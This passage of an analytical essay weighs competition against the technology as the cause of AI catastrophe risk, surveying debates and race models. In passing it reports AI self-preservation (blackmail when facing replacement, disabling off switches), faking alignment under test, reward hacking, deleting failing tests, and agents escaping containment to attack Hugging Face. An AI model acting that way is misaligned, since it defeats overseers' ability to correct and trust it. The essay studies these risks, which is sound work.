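Christiano doubted that the group would win, because people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence. Critch replied that those people would often find it easiest to invest in the efficient group or copy it, and that people with simple, shared aims may cooperate better than people with mixed ones. Christiano asked for an example, arguing that an American manufacturer that freely gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition should eliminate that kind of cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other lower prices if both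 gained, but any two companies with ordinary aims could make the same bargain. He never gave a concrete reason why the efficient groups would cooperate better than the countries they belonged to, which leaves a gap in the story.

### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, raised a political objection. A few great powers control most of the world's economic and military strength, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their leaders had AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about a coming disaster, the advisers would tell them that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was going to die. The leaders could then force companies to slow down. The great powers would also be few enough to bargain with one another, and rich enough to pay for safety while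 staying ahead of smaller rivals.

Shulman compared this to the avoidance of nuclear war, where leaders expect to be among the victims, rather than to climate policy, where much of the harm falls on other people and later generations. The comparison fits a sudden and obvious threat better than it fits the production web scenario, in which life seems to improve until it is too late. Shulman would answer that honest AI advisers could see further ahead than people can. He accepted that this might change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

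War is a harder case for Shulman's argument. In a story from Critch's post, two countries program their weapons to retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Critch noted that the policy of deterring threats with threats is an essential cause of that disaster. But the malfunction is essential too, and a malfunctioning system isn't doing what its owner wants. A commenter therefore proposed a version without a malfunction. In it, AI advisers sincerely want to help their governments but are bad at bargaining. They persuade the governments to commit to automatic retaliation, and a crisis then triggers the commitments.

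Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly give such power to incompetent systems, and expected an AI system that capable to forecast the danger reasonably well. The commenter replied that leaders might wrongly assume a system was good at diplomacy because it was good at other tasks, and that competition might rush them into using it. This is perhaps the best example of a disaster among aligned systems, although it depends on a lack of skill, which is partly a matter of design.

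Shulman concluded that reasonably effective alignment would remove a "supermajority" of the risk. But he also called competitive pressure the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He was therefore arguing that competition does most of its harm through badly aligned systems.

In 2021, Critch personally estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would keep reducing their control over their technology until everyone died. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a single system or power taking over the world. These estimates can't be used to calculate competition's share of the risk, because the 10% includes disasters that might also require misaligned systems, and the 3% could include a takeover by a system that its developer released early to beat a rival.

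Critch came closer to dividing responsibility when he wrote that if humanity survives, it will be mostly because of progress in bargaining, cooperation and governance rather than alignment. He suggested defining "mostly because of" by the Shapley value, a formula for dividing credit for a joint result among its contributors, but he did not calculate it. Part of his reasoning was that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their systems do what the companies want, so researchers could add more by working on cooperation. Christiano replied that customers may be content with a system that only appears to do a good job, so the market may stop paying for alignment before systems are safe.

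### Removing either failure

A week after Critch's post, Christiano (2021) published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he considered similar to Critch's story in many ways. In it, developers train AI systems to produce results that people rate highly, and the systems sometimes produce results that only look good, such as an investment that turns out to be a Ponzi scheme. People respond with better measurements and more checks. As AI does more of the world's work, the checks fail to keep up, until people can't distinguish a world going well from one that only appears to be. Christiano presented this story as a failure of alignment, whereas Critch had presented his as a failure of coordination.

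Rohin Shah said in a comment drafted for his *Alignment Newsletter* that he thought both failures made the stories much more plausible, and that eliminating either one, or making it much less severe, would make them implausible. Critch replied, "Yes, I agree with this."

Critch's own calculation illustrates how this might work. Suppose an automated company makes a million decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Without human checks, disaster is almost certain. The risk would fall to about 1% if the company could afford to keep checks that caught all but one in 10,000 of the errors, or if it dropped the checks but used a system that made 10,000 times fewer errors. Each remedy alone removes about 99% of the risk, so their effects overlap, as they did in the shed fire.

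In a comment, Shah conceded to those who blame competition that imperfect systems might be safe enough if companies were able to supervise them, and to their opponents that a race would be much less dangerous if the systems needed little supervision. By the test, the production web needs both causes, so competition is not decisive by itself. Shah guessed that an extra technical researcher would still do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but thought it mattered more which subject interested the researcher.

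The agreement covers only these two stories. Shulman thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even if both had aligned advisers. In that case every AI would already be doing what its owner wanted, so better alignment would not prevent the disaster.

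## The argument that the technology is the decisive cause

The opposite test removes the competition and keeps the technology. Suppose only one developer can build advanced AI, and it takes every precaution it knows but keeps using today's methods. The chance of a disaster anyway is the residual technical risk. If that chance is high, ending the race would not be enough to prevent a disaster unless the developer also changed its methods. If it is low, today's methods are dangerous mainly when a developer is careless or in a hurry.

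Several prominent researchers think the chance is high, but they blame different features of the technology.

### Goals that nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques". Soares was slightly less absolute in an interview with Mounk, where he called this the most likely outcome.

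They argue that developers grow modern AI rather than designing it. A model consists of a huge number of numerical weights, and a training program adjusts them automatically until the model's outputs score well. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to growing a plant without knowing its biology. The developers can read every weight but can't tell from them what the system is aiming at. The argument runs roughly as follows:

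1. Training rewards good behaviour, but it doesn't let developers write or read a system's goals.
2. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training.
3. A very capable system will therefore probably have goals that nobody chose.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and without people who can switch the system off.
5. A superintelligence would be able to take the resources and remove the people.

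None of these steps involves a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the book's website, that it doesn't matter who wins the race or how careful the winner claims to be, because an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". They rate AI developers as less competent than the people who ran Chernobyl. They would even close Safe Superintelligence, the company started by Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

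In a December 2025 review for Lawfare, Kraus thought the book left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question matters most for the test, because a careful developer could use weaker systems to study the problem.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes the first step, arguing that companies write the goal-setting and planning parts of an agent by hand. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that developers commonly use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach systems to pursue goals. That training changes the network itself, so the hand-written software around the network doesn't determine which goals it has learned to pursue.

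Another difficulty is that Yudkowsky was already predicting disaster in 2008, when he expected AI to look nothing like today's models. If a superintelligence written by hand would have been just as deadly, then growing the system fails the but-for test, and the cause is any superintelligence that people don't know how to direct.

### An objective that leaves something out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blames the practice of giving machines fixed objectives. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) drew on Russell's point that the danger lies in a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions that achieve the objective its designer specified. People can't list everything they care about, and a machine that is good at its task will sacrifice whatever they left out if doing so helps it achieve that objective.

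Soares used the example of a magic broom told to fill a cauldron. If the broom scores 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, it has a reason to keep pouring, since more water slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. It also has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fill the cauldron if someone switches it off.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine assigns its plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine first shows the plan to an owner who knows which is true, the owner will stop it if it is harmful, and the average rises to 6. The machine therefore does best by showing the owner the plan and not disabling its own off switch. A machine that was certain the plan was worth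 10 would gain nothing by showing it to the owner, and might lose if the owner stopped it by mistake.

The calculation depends on the owner being able to judge the plan, which becomes less likely as plans get more complicated. It also assumes that developers can make a machine uncertain in the right way. Bengio and colleagues distinguish goal misspecification, in which people state the wrong goal, from goal misgeneralization, in which the system behaves well in training but learns a different goal from the one stated. Russell's remedy addresses misspecification, but Yudkowsky and Soares would expect misgeneralization to lead to disaster even if somebody had written down a perfect objective.

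### Systems that act

Bengio and colleagues blame agency, the ability to act in the world in pursuit of goals. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. People might make a bargain with such an agent, but the bargain would probably last only until the agent could win a fight. An agent weaker than people also has a reason to pretend to be aligned, so good behaviour in tests would give a careful developer little reassurance.

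They propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, as when an election forecast sways voters, so the system could make its predictions as though the system itself didn't exist. It could also check other AI agents by estimating the probability that an action would cause harm before the agent took it, and blocking the action if the estimate was above a limit that people had set.

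The proposal has gaps that its designers acknowledge. Its strongest guarantees hold only as computing power grows without limit, so real systems would have to rely on approximations. People could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, following its answer and reporting the result. A careful developer with no rivals could refuse to do this, but among many developers, some might do it for profit or military advantage. Keeping the design safe would then require laws and security.

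Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that the problem begins with what models learn from human writing. In simulations, models that faced replacement have resorted to blackmail. Sornette and colleagues see this as an extreme form of ordinary hard bargaining, which is common in the treaties, contracts and ultimatums in the training data. Further training makes cooperation more common but does not erase the harsher conduct, which can return under pressure. A careful developer using the same writing would inherit this problem, though it could try to keep its systems out of situations that provoke such conduct.

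Each account of the fault calls for a different comparison and leaves a different danger in place.

| What is at fault | Alternative to compare it with | Danger that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that nobody chose (Yudkowsky and Soares) | A system whose goals its builders can set and read | The builders set a bad goal |
| A fixed objective (Russell) | A machine that is unsure what people want | Training produces some other goal |
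| Agency (Bengio and colleagues) | A system that only answers questions | People misuse the answers or turn the system into an agent |
| Habits learned from human conduct (Sornette and colleagues) | A system that doesn't learn to imitate people | The system learns harmful goals from rewards |

The researchers can't simply add up their claims, because a question-answering system might avoid several of the faults at once. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the related complaint that slightly different stories of an AI takeover call for substantially different research and policy.

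### Corporations as a model for the feared machine

Some critics think these arguments describe capitalism by accident. Ted Chiang argued in BuzzFeed that Silicon Valley's technologists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", because the superintelligence they imagine pursues its goal regardless of the consequences, just like the companies they run. He wrote this before the interview in which he said that most fears about AI are fears about capitalism.

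Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted that corporations resemble a superintelligence but denied that this was evidence against the danger. Corporations pursue money and a superintelligence might pursue something else, but either could know what people value without caring about it. A fusion power plant resembles a star because both work by fusion, and nobody thinks this makes fusion plants impossible. Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, but misconduct in Hollywood is not evidence about the climate. Alexander added that the worry came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Yudkowsky, not from Silicon Valley.

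Alexander's reply succeeds against anyone who uses the likeness between capitalism and AI to dismiss the technology as a cause. Several of his readers thought Chiang was instead warning that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons billionaires think AI is. One reader connected the two dangers, because the most likely builders of a powerful AI are corporations whose main aim is money. Other readers complained that Alexander had given no reason to think a superintelligence would be dangerous. He had linked to such reasons elsewhere, but the essay itself only rebuts a bad argument for ignoring them.

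In 2026, after the companies called for a slowdown, critics suggested that the warnings were a scheme to raise share prices or exclude competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander also noted that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

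This is good evidence that the fear isn't a sales technique, but poor evidence about which cause is decisive, because people can worry about both the technology and the incentives. Amodei told an interviewer in 2017 that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. The surveyed researchers were also forecasting what would happen in the actual world, where developers compete.

### Dangerous designs that pay

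Even if agents are the problem, competition could be the reason companies build them. Bengio and colleagues say that competition among companies and among countries favours systems that are more independent and therefore more dangerous. They cite Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars.

Much of that money would tempt a monopolist too, because a system that can do a week's work alone is worth more than one that only answers questions, whoever sells it. But a company with rivals could lose more by waiting. A monopolist that delayed a product worth $100 billion a year by three years would lose $300 billion but keep the market, while a company with rivals might lose the market for good.

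The objection suggests that few real developers would behave like the one in the test. It doesn't show that the developer in the test would be safe, because someone who chose agents after long thought would face the same technical problem as someone who chose them for bad reasons. However, the problem might never arise if the careful developer could get most of the profit from a safer design. Bengio and colleagues hope that such a design would also make it easier for countries to agree on limits, since they would have less to give up. But in Nielsen's account of ChatGPT, better alignment intensified the race, which suggests that a safer design could make agreement harder.

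### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that the developer decides the outcome. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that most of its risks come from how people deploy it. They consider catastrophic misalignment "speculative" and look for the main defences outside the model, in secure computer networks, financial controls and safety regulation.

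Their reason is that organizations try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. A superintelligence that kills everyone to make paperclips would have had to pass many such trials without revealing its lack of common sense.

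Narayanan and Kapoor don't think competition decides the outcome either. Carmakers compete, but crashes caused by faulty cars are easy to trace and damage the maker's reputation. The harms of social media are much harder to trace, and regulators were slow to act when TikTok pressured its rivals to rely more on recommendations. On this view, the same amount of rivalry can be safe in one industry and harmful in another, depending on the institutions around it.

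One of their own examples is less favourable to their argument. A tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This was a design mistake, and hospitals discovered it only after they began using the tool. Testing in stages caught the error because the failure was visible and patients could still get help from doctors. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would pass the same trials.

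Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can study by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems as detectors. They concede that some designs are more prone to misalignment, especially those that use reinforcement learning to pursue a single objective over a long period. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect real-world agents built this way to be useless more often than dangerous.

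The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that control is enough without alignment and that policymakers can give speculative risks a low priority. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents also weakens the case for relying on cautious customers. The agents had escaped from a closed environment, so no hospital or bank could try them on minor tasks first. Strong defences at Hugging Face would still have helped. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor later stressed that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, and that institutions will have to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw.

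### How much of the risk would time remove?

The most important advantage of having no rivals is being able to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to current techniques and understanding, and *The Problem*, MIRI's shorter statement of its case, opposes building superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A developer who waited for that consensus would no longer be using the methods they condemn. The main question is therefore how large the residual technical risk is today and how quickly it would fall if nobody had to hurry.

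Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gave some of the few estimates that bear on both questions. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if developers make almost no effort to prevent one, and at 7% if strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work. The second figure is 91% lower, but the extra time doesn't account for all of the difference, because that plan also includes much more spending on safety and slower growth in capability.

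The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on it, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that none of the default paths to superintelligence is safe. Readers disagreed about how much the delay would achieve. One, who thought it would mainly give somebody time to think of a miracle, put a 95% probability on human extinction within three years of the discovery of a very efficient algorithm for superintelligence, even if only the two governments had it.

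Commenters under *The Problem* came closer to explaining why people disagree. One thought that a three-year period with AI systems roughly as capable as people, but not yet superhuman, would make a takeover about three times less likely. A developer without rivals could choose to create such a period. Another commenter doubted that a few years would be enough, and compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city. Whatever the keepers learn from the baby has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down, whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade.

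The second commenter imagined 24 differences between systems whose failures people can survive and systems whose failures they can't. Developers might see early signs of 12 and predict another six, which leaves six surprises. If extra time reduced the surprises to three, and each surprise had the same independent chance of being fatal, the benefit of waiting would depend heavily on that chance.

| Chance that each surprise is fatal | Risk with six surprises | Risk with three surprises | Proportion of the risk removed |
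|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 3% | 49% |
| 10% | 47% | 27% | 42% |
| 50% | 98% | 88% | 11% |

In the bottom row the technology is close to decisive, because even a patient developer will probably fail. In the middle row, hurrying adds 20 percentage points to a risk that is already alarming. Optimists dispute both the size of the chance and the number of surprises. One commenter noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, despite the many differences between the two places. The commenter worried mainly about a system actively working against its developers, because it would choose to fail at the worst moment.

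Waiting could also help by revealing whether there is a danger at all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare speculative risks to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's methods always lead to catastrophe and a 90% chance that they never do. If research had an 80% chance of exposing a fatal flaw if there was one, a developer who stopped on finding it would reduce the risk from 10% to 2%. A developer in a race might get the same results and carry on. But if each launch instead had a random 10% chance of causing catastrophe, measuring that chance more accurately would not reduce it, and the developer would need a better method.

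Developers could get some idea of the size of the problem by recording how often a safety method that works on one model fails on the next. A commenter under *The Problem* thought that if methods against cheating kept working while developers increased capability slowly, those methods would probably still work after another tenfold increase in effective computing power. A pessimist replied that the methods were already failing, since one of Anthropic's models had been deleting tests that its code couldn't pass. A long run of successes would be a reason to lower the estimate of the remaining risk, but all of them would come from systems too weak to take over.

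## Estimating what competition adds with race models

A developer without rivals would still leave residual technical risk. Competition adds to this risk if it leads developers to skip precautions they would otherwise take. Nobody can measure the added risk directly, because there is only one AI industry and its developers are already racing. Economists and philosophers have instead built race models, in which developers choose how much safety to give up to finish first.

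### A race between n teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). It also has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team.

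The size of μ determines how much cutting corners helps a team. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1, and the weakest possible team can match the strongest possible team that takes full precautions. If μ is 20, the extra point makes little difference. A high μ therefore means that skill matters much more than haste in developing the technology.

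A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then in identical positions, so they choose the same level of safety and each has a 1/n chance of winning. We can find that level by asking what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

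1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. The expected gain is ε × se/μ.
3. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and a disaster is now more likely by ε if it does. The expected cost is ε/n.

The team keeps cutting corners until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en). No team can then do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is 1 − s:

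risk = 1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and 0 otherwise

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | μ | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% |

The number of teams and their enmity describe the competition, while μ depends mostly on the technology. Because the formula contains both suspected causes, analysts can use it to practise dividing a risk between them.

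The formula doesn't cover a single team, but a team without rivals wins whatever it does, so it gains nothing by cutting corners and takes every precaution. The risk is then zero, so all of the risk in the model comes from competition. This follows from the assumption that full precautions make the technology perfectly safe, which Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would reject.

### What rivals know about each other

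In this model, knowing more about capability can make teams more reckless. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk is zero if neither knows anything about capability, because both take full precautions. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, because the extra danger matters to it only if it wins, and it doesn't expect to win. If its rival turns out to be weak too, the winner will have cut corners. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. A leader that is ahead by only 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the other team would benefit from cutting corners to overtake it.

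A different kind of knowledge, that of whether a rival has stopped, can make a race safer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that watch each other as they advance and can each stop for good at any time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to follow. If each learns of the other's stopping after a long enough delay, the firms may never stop, and disaster is then certain. A firm also has little reason to stop if it strongly suspects that its rival is the kind that never does.

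In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh allowed firms to pause and resume. They found restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable systems for a while before releasing them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Firms in this model learn about each other's conduct in time to respond to it, whereas the teams in the 2013 model learn about each other's ability but choose their level of safety only once, so they can't reward a rival's caution.

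### Whether more rivals make a race worse

In the 2013 model, more teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With a μ of 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

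In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Spending on safety reduces the chance that the system causes a catastrophe. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed. Ten companies with a tenth of the industry's chips each would therefore build AGI sooner than two companies with half each, and it would be more dangerous.

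The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that size, the expected value of AGI is negative even for the firm that builds it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 150, and otherwise the winner gains 100 and the others get nothing. On average, the winner loses 25, but a firm that stays out while another wins loses 75. Each firm would therefore rather win than let another win, although all would be better off if nobody built AGI.

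The critical size also determines whether giving every firm more resources is dangerous. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the firms can increase both safety and speed. Above the critical size, the extra resources increase the risk. An analyst who attributed part of the risk to abundant computing power would therefore need to specify how many firms had it.

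*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same economists, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a catastrophe follows if anyone passes an unknown threshold. A lone developer is fairly safe, two rivals are the worst case, and adding more rivals makes the players less reckless.

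The reason is that a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more players. The benefit of loosening the restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. The loss from a catastrophe shrinks less as players are added, because a player who was unlikely to win would still die.

However, this result holds only if the prize is fairly small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Solving Polborn's equilibrium condition for two and three players shows that three are more reckless than two if the prize is larger than the loss. The effect of adding a competitor therefore depends on whether it brings its own resources or takes a share of the existing ones, and on how much the competitors want to win.

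### When shared ruin stops deterring

It seems natural that a sufficiently terrible risk would frighten developers into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that it wouldn't if everyone shares the ruin. In this model, which Tan first posted in December 2025, two players each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other. Deployment costs I. With probability p the system is safe and brings the leader a prize worth V, while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise, both suffer a loss of D:

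leader's payoff = pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − p)D

A player decides whether to go first by comparing the two payoffs. The expected ruin, (1 − p)D, appears in both, so it cancels out. Going first is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and ruin would cost each player $1 trillion. A player will deploy if the prize is worth more than $12.5 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than $262.5 billion. Between those two figures, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", the players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If ruin cost ten times as much, the upper limit would rise to about $2.5 trillion, but the lower limit would not change.

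Beliefs about rivals can make players more eager to go first. Suppose each player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%. Each then believes that going first would reduce the expected loss from a catastrophe by $100 billion. That is more than the cost of deployment, so each would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Under these beliefs, greater fear of a catastrophe makes a player more eager to build the system itself.

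D cancels out only if we assume that when one player waits, the other will deploy. Tan acknowledges this, describing a race already under way in which the opponent accelerates by default. But if waiting might persuade the other player to wait too, it could prevent the ruin, and D would no longer cancel out.

The comparison also leaves out the benefit of more time for safety research. In Tan's model, the longer this research lasts, the more likely the system is to be safe. If that probability approached certainty at a rate of 10% a month, it would be 45% after six months and 91% after two years. Two players who could wait together would therefore have a strong reason to do so.

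### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The same assumption about the rival is central to a wider dispute. Martin was one of many to liken the race to a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon used that game in a RAND report and expected incentives to keep favouring acceleration. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, started from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most growth but both sides choose sabotage.

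A philosophy teacher who writes as Ikaxas disagreed in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in a stag hunt each does better by matching the other, and both prefer mutual restraint. The game is named after hunters who must work together to catch a stag, so each will settle for a rabbit if the others seem likely to leave.

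In Ikaxas's model, nothing changes if neither side builds a superintelligence. A side that builds a controllable one gains W, and its opponent loses the same amount. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. If the winner loses control of its system, both sides lose much more than W. The table gives one side's expected payoffs when W is 10 and each side loses 90 if the winner loses control.

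| Chance that the winner loses control | What the rival does | Payoff from building | Payoff from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pauses | 5 | 0 |
| 5% | Builds | −4.5 | −14 |
| 20% | Pauses | −10 | 0 |
| 20% | Builds | −18 | −26 |

At 5%, building is better whether the rival builds or pauses, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a side should build only if its rival does, so the race is a stag hunt. Tan's cancellation occurs in the rows where the rival builds, because the danger is the same whatever this side does. In the rows where the rival pauses, building creates a danger that would not otherwise exist.

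The game changes when the chance of losing control reaches W/(W + D), where W is the size of the prize and D is the size of the loss. This threshold is 50% if the loss is as large as the prize, 10% if it is nine times as large, and 1% if it is 99 times as large. Ikaxas was replying to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". According to the formula, that is true only if the loss is no larger than the prize.

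A commenter pointed out that the leaders making these decisions may value winning very highly, because a superintelligence built soon enough might save them from ageing and death. Valuing winning that highly would raise the threshold. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argued more broadly that the situation should not be called an arms race, because going fast is not clearly in a developer's own interest.

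The two sides may also disagree about the danger. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and one side puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will build whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will build too. The more optimistic side therefore decides the outcome, much as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model.

Even if both sides know they are in a stag hunt, they may race because neither can be sure of the other. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that this becomes less likely as the danger grows, at least when firms can watch and respond to each other. Of racing and restraint, only racing can last in their model with pauses when the risk is low, either can last when it is moderate, and only restraint can last when it is high. In the RAND model, by Tan's account, cooperation similarly becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving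 first.

The dispute matters for causation because the two games differ in what would make a developer stop. In a stag hunt, a developer would stop if it believed its rival's promise to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would do better to break its own promise and continue, even if it believed its rival. Mistrust would therefore be one cause of a catastrophe that followed a stag hunt, along with the rewards for winning.

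### An estimate with numbers

Most race models show only the direction of competition's effect. Gan (2026) tries to estimate its size in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, each of three companies decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also means spending longer with dangerous systems in use.

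When the three companies race, each spends half of its computing power on capability, the period lasts 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint profit, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%, so competition adds 69 percentage points. Compared with a race between two companies, where the risk is 53%, the third company adds only 22 points. If one company alone slows to the common rule's pace, the risk falls only to 57%, because its rivals slow much less.

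Gan also divided the effect of competition into two parts. The companies want to win a commercial prize, and each ignores most of the harm that its speed could do to the others. Removing the reward for speed reduces the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. But if each company first has to take full account of the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the reward then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The two parts interact, so the share attributed to the reward depends on which part is removed first.

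Several of these figures are assumptions rather than measurements. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies would use half of their computing power on capability, then calculated how much arriving early would have to improve their chances of winning for them to choose that share. If the race starts from a risk of 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, so competition adds only 21 percentage points.

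The model also holds each company's spending on safety fixed, ignores revenue from customers during the race, and assumes that the danger ends when the race ends. Gan describes the result as an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk.

### The technology inside a race model

Every race model needs a rule for how precautions affect risk, and the modeller has to supply it. The models therefore calculate how much risk competition adds if that rule is correct, but they can't show whether it is correct for the actual technology.

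We can show this with the 2013 model by dropping its assumption that full precautions remove all danger. Suppose some technical risk remains however careful the winner is. A level of safety that gave a 50% chance of success in the original model now gives half the chance a fully careful team would have. The benefit of winning and the loss from cutting corners shrink in the same proportion, so the teams choose the same level of safety as before. The table shows the result for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.

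| Residual technical risk | Risk with one careful team | Risk with two racing teams | Added by competition |
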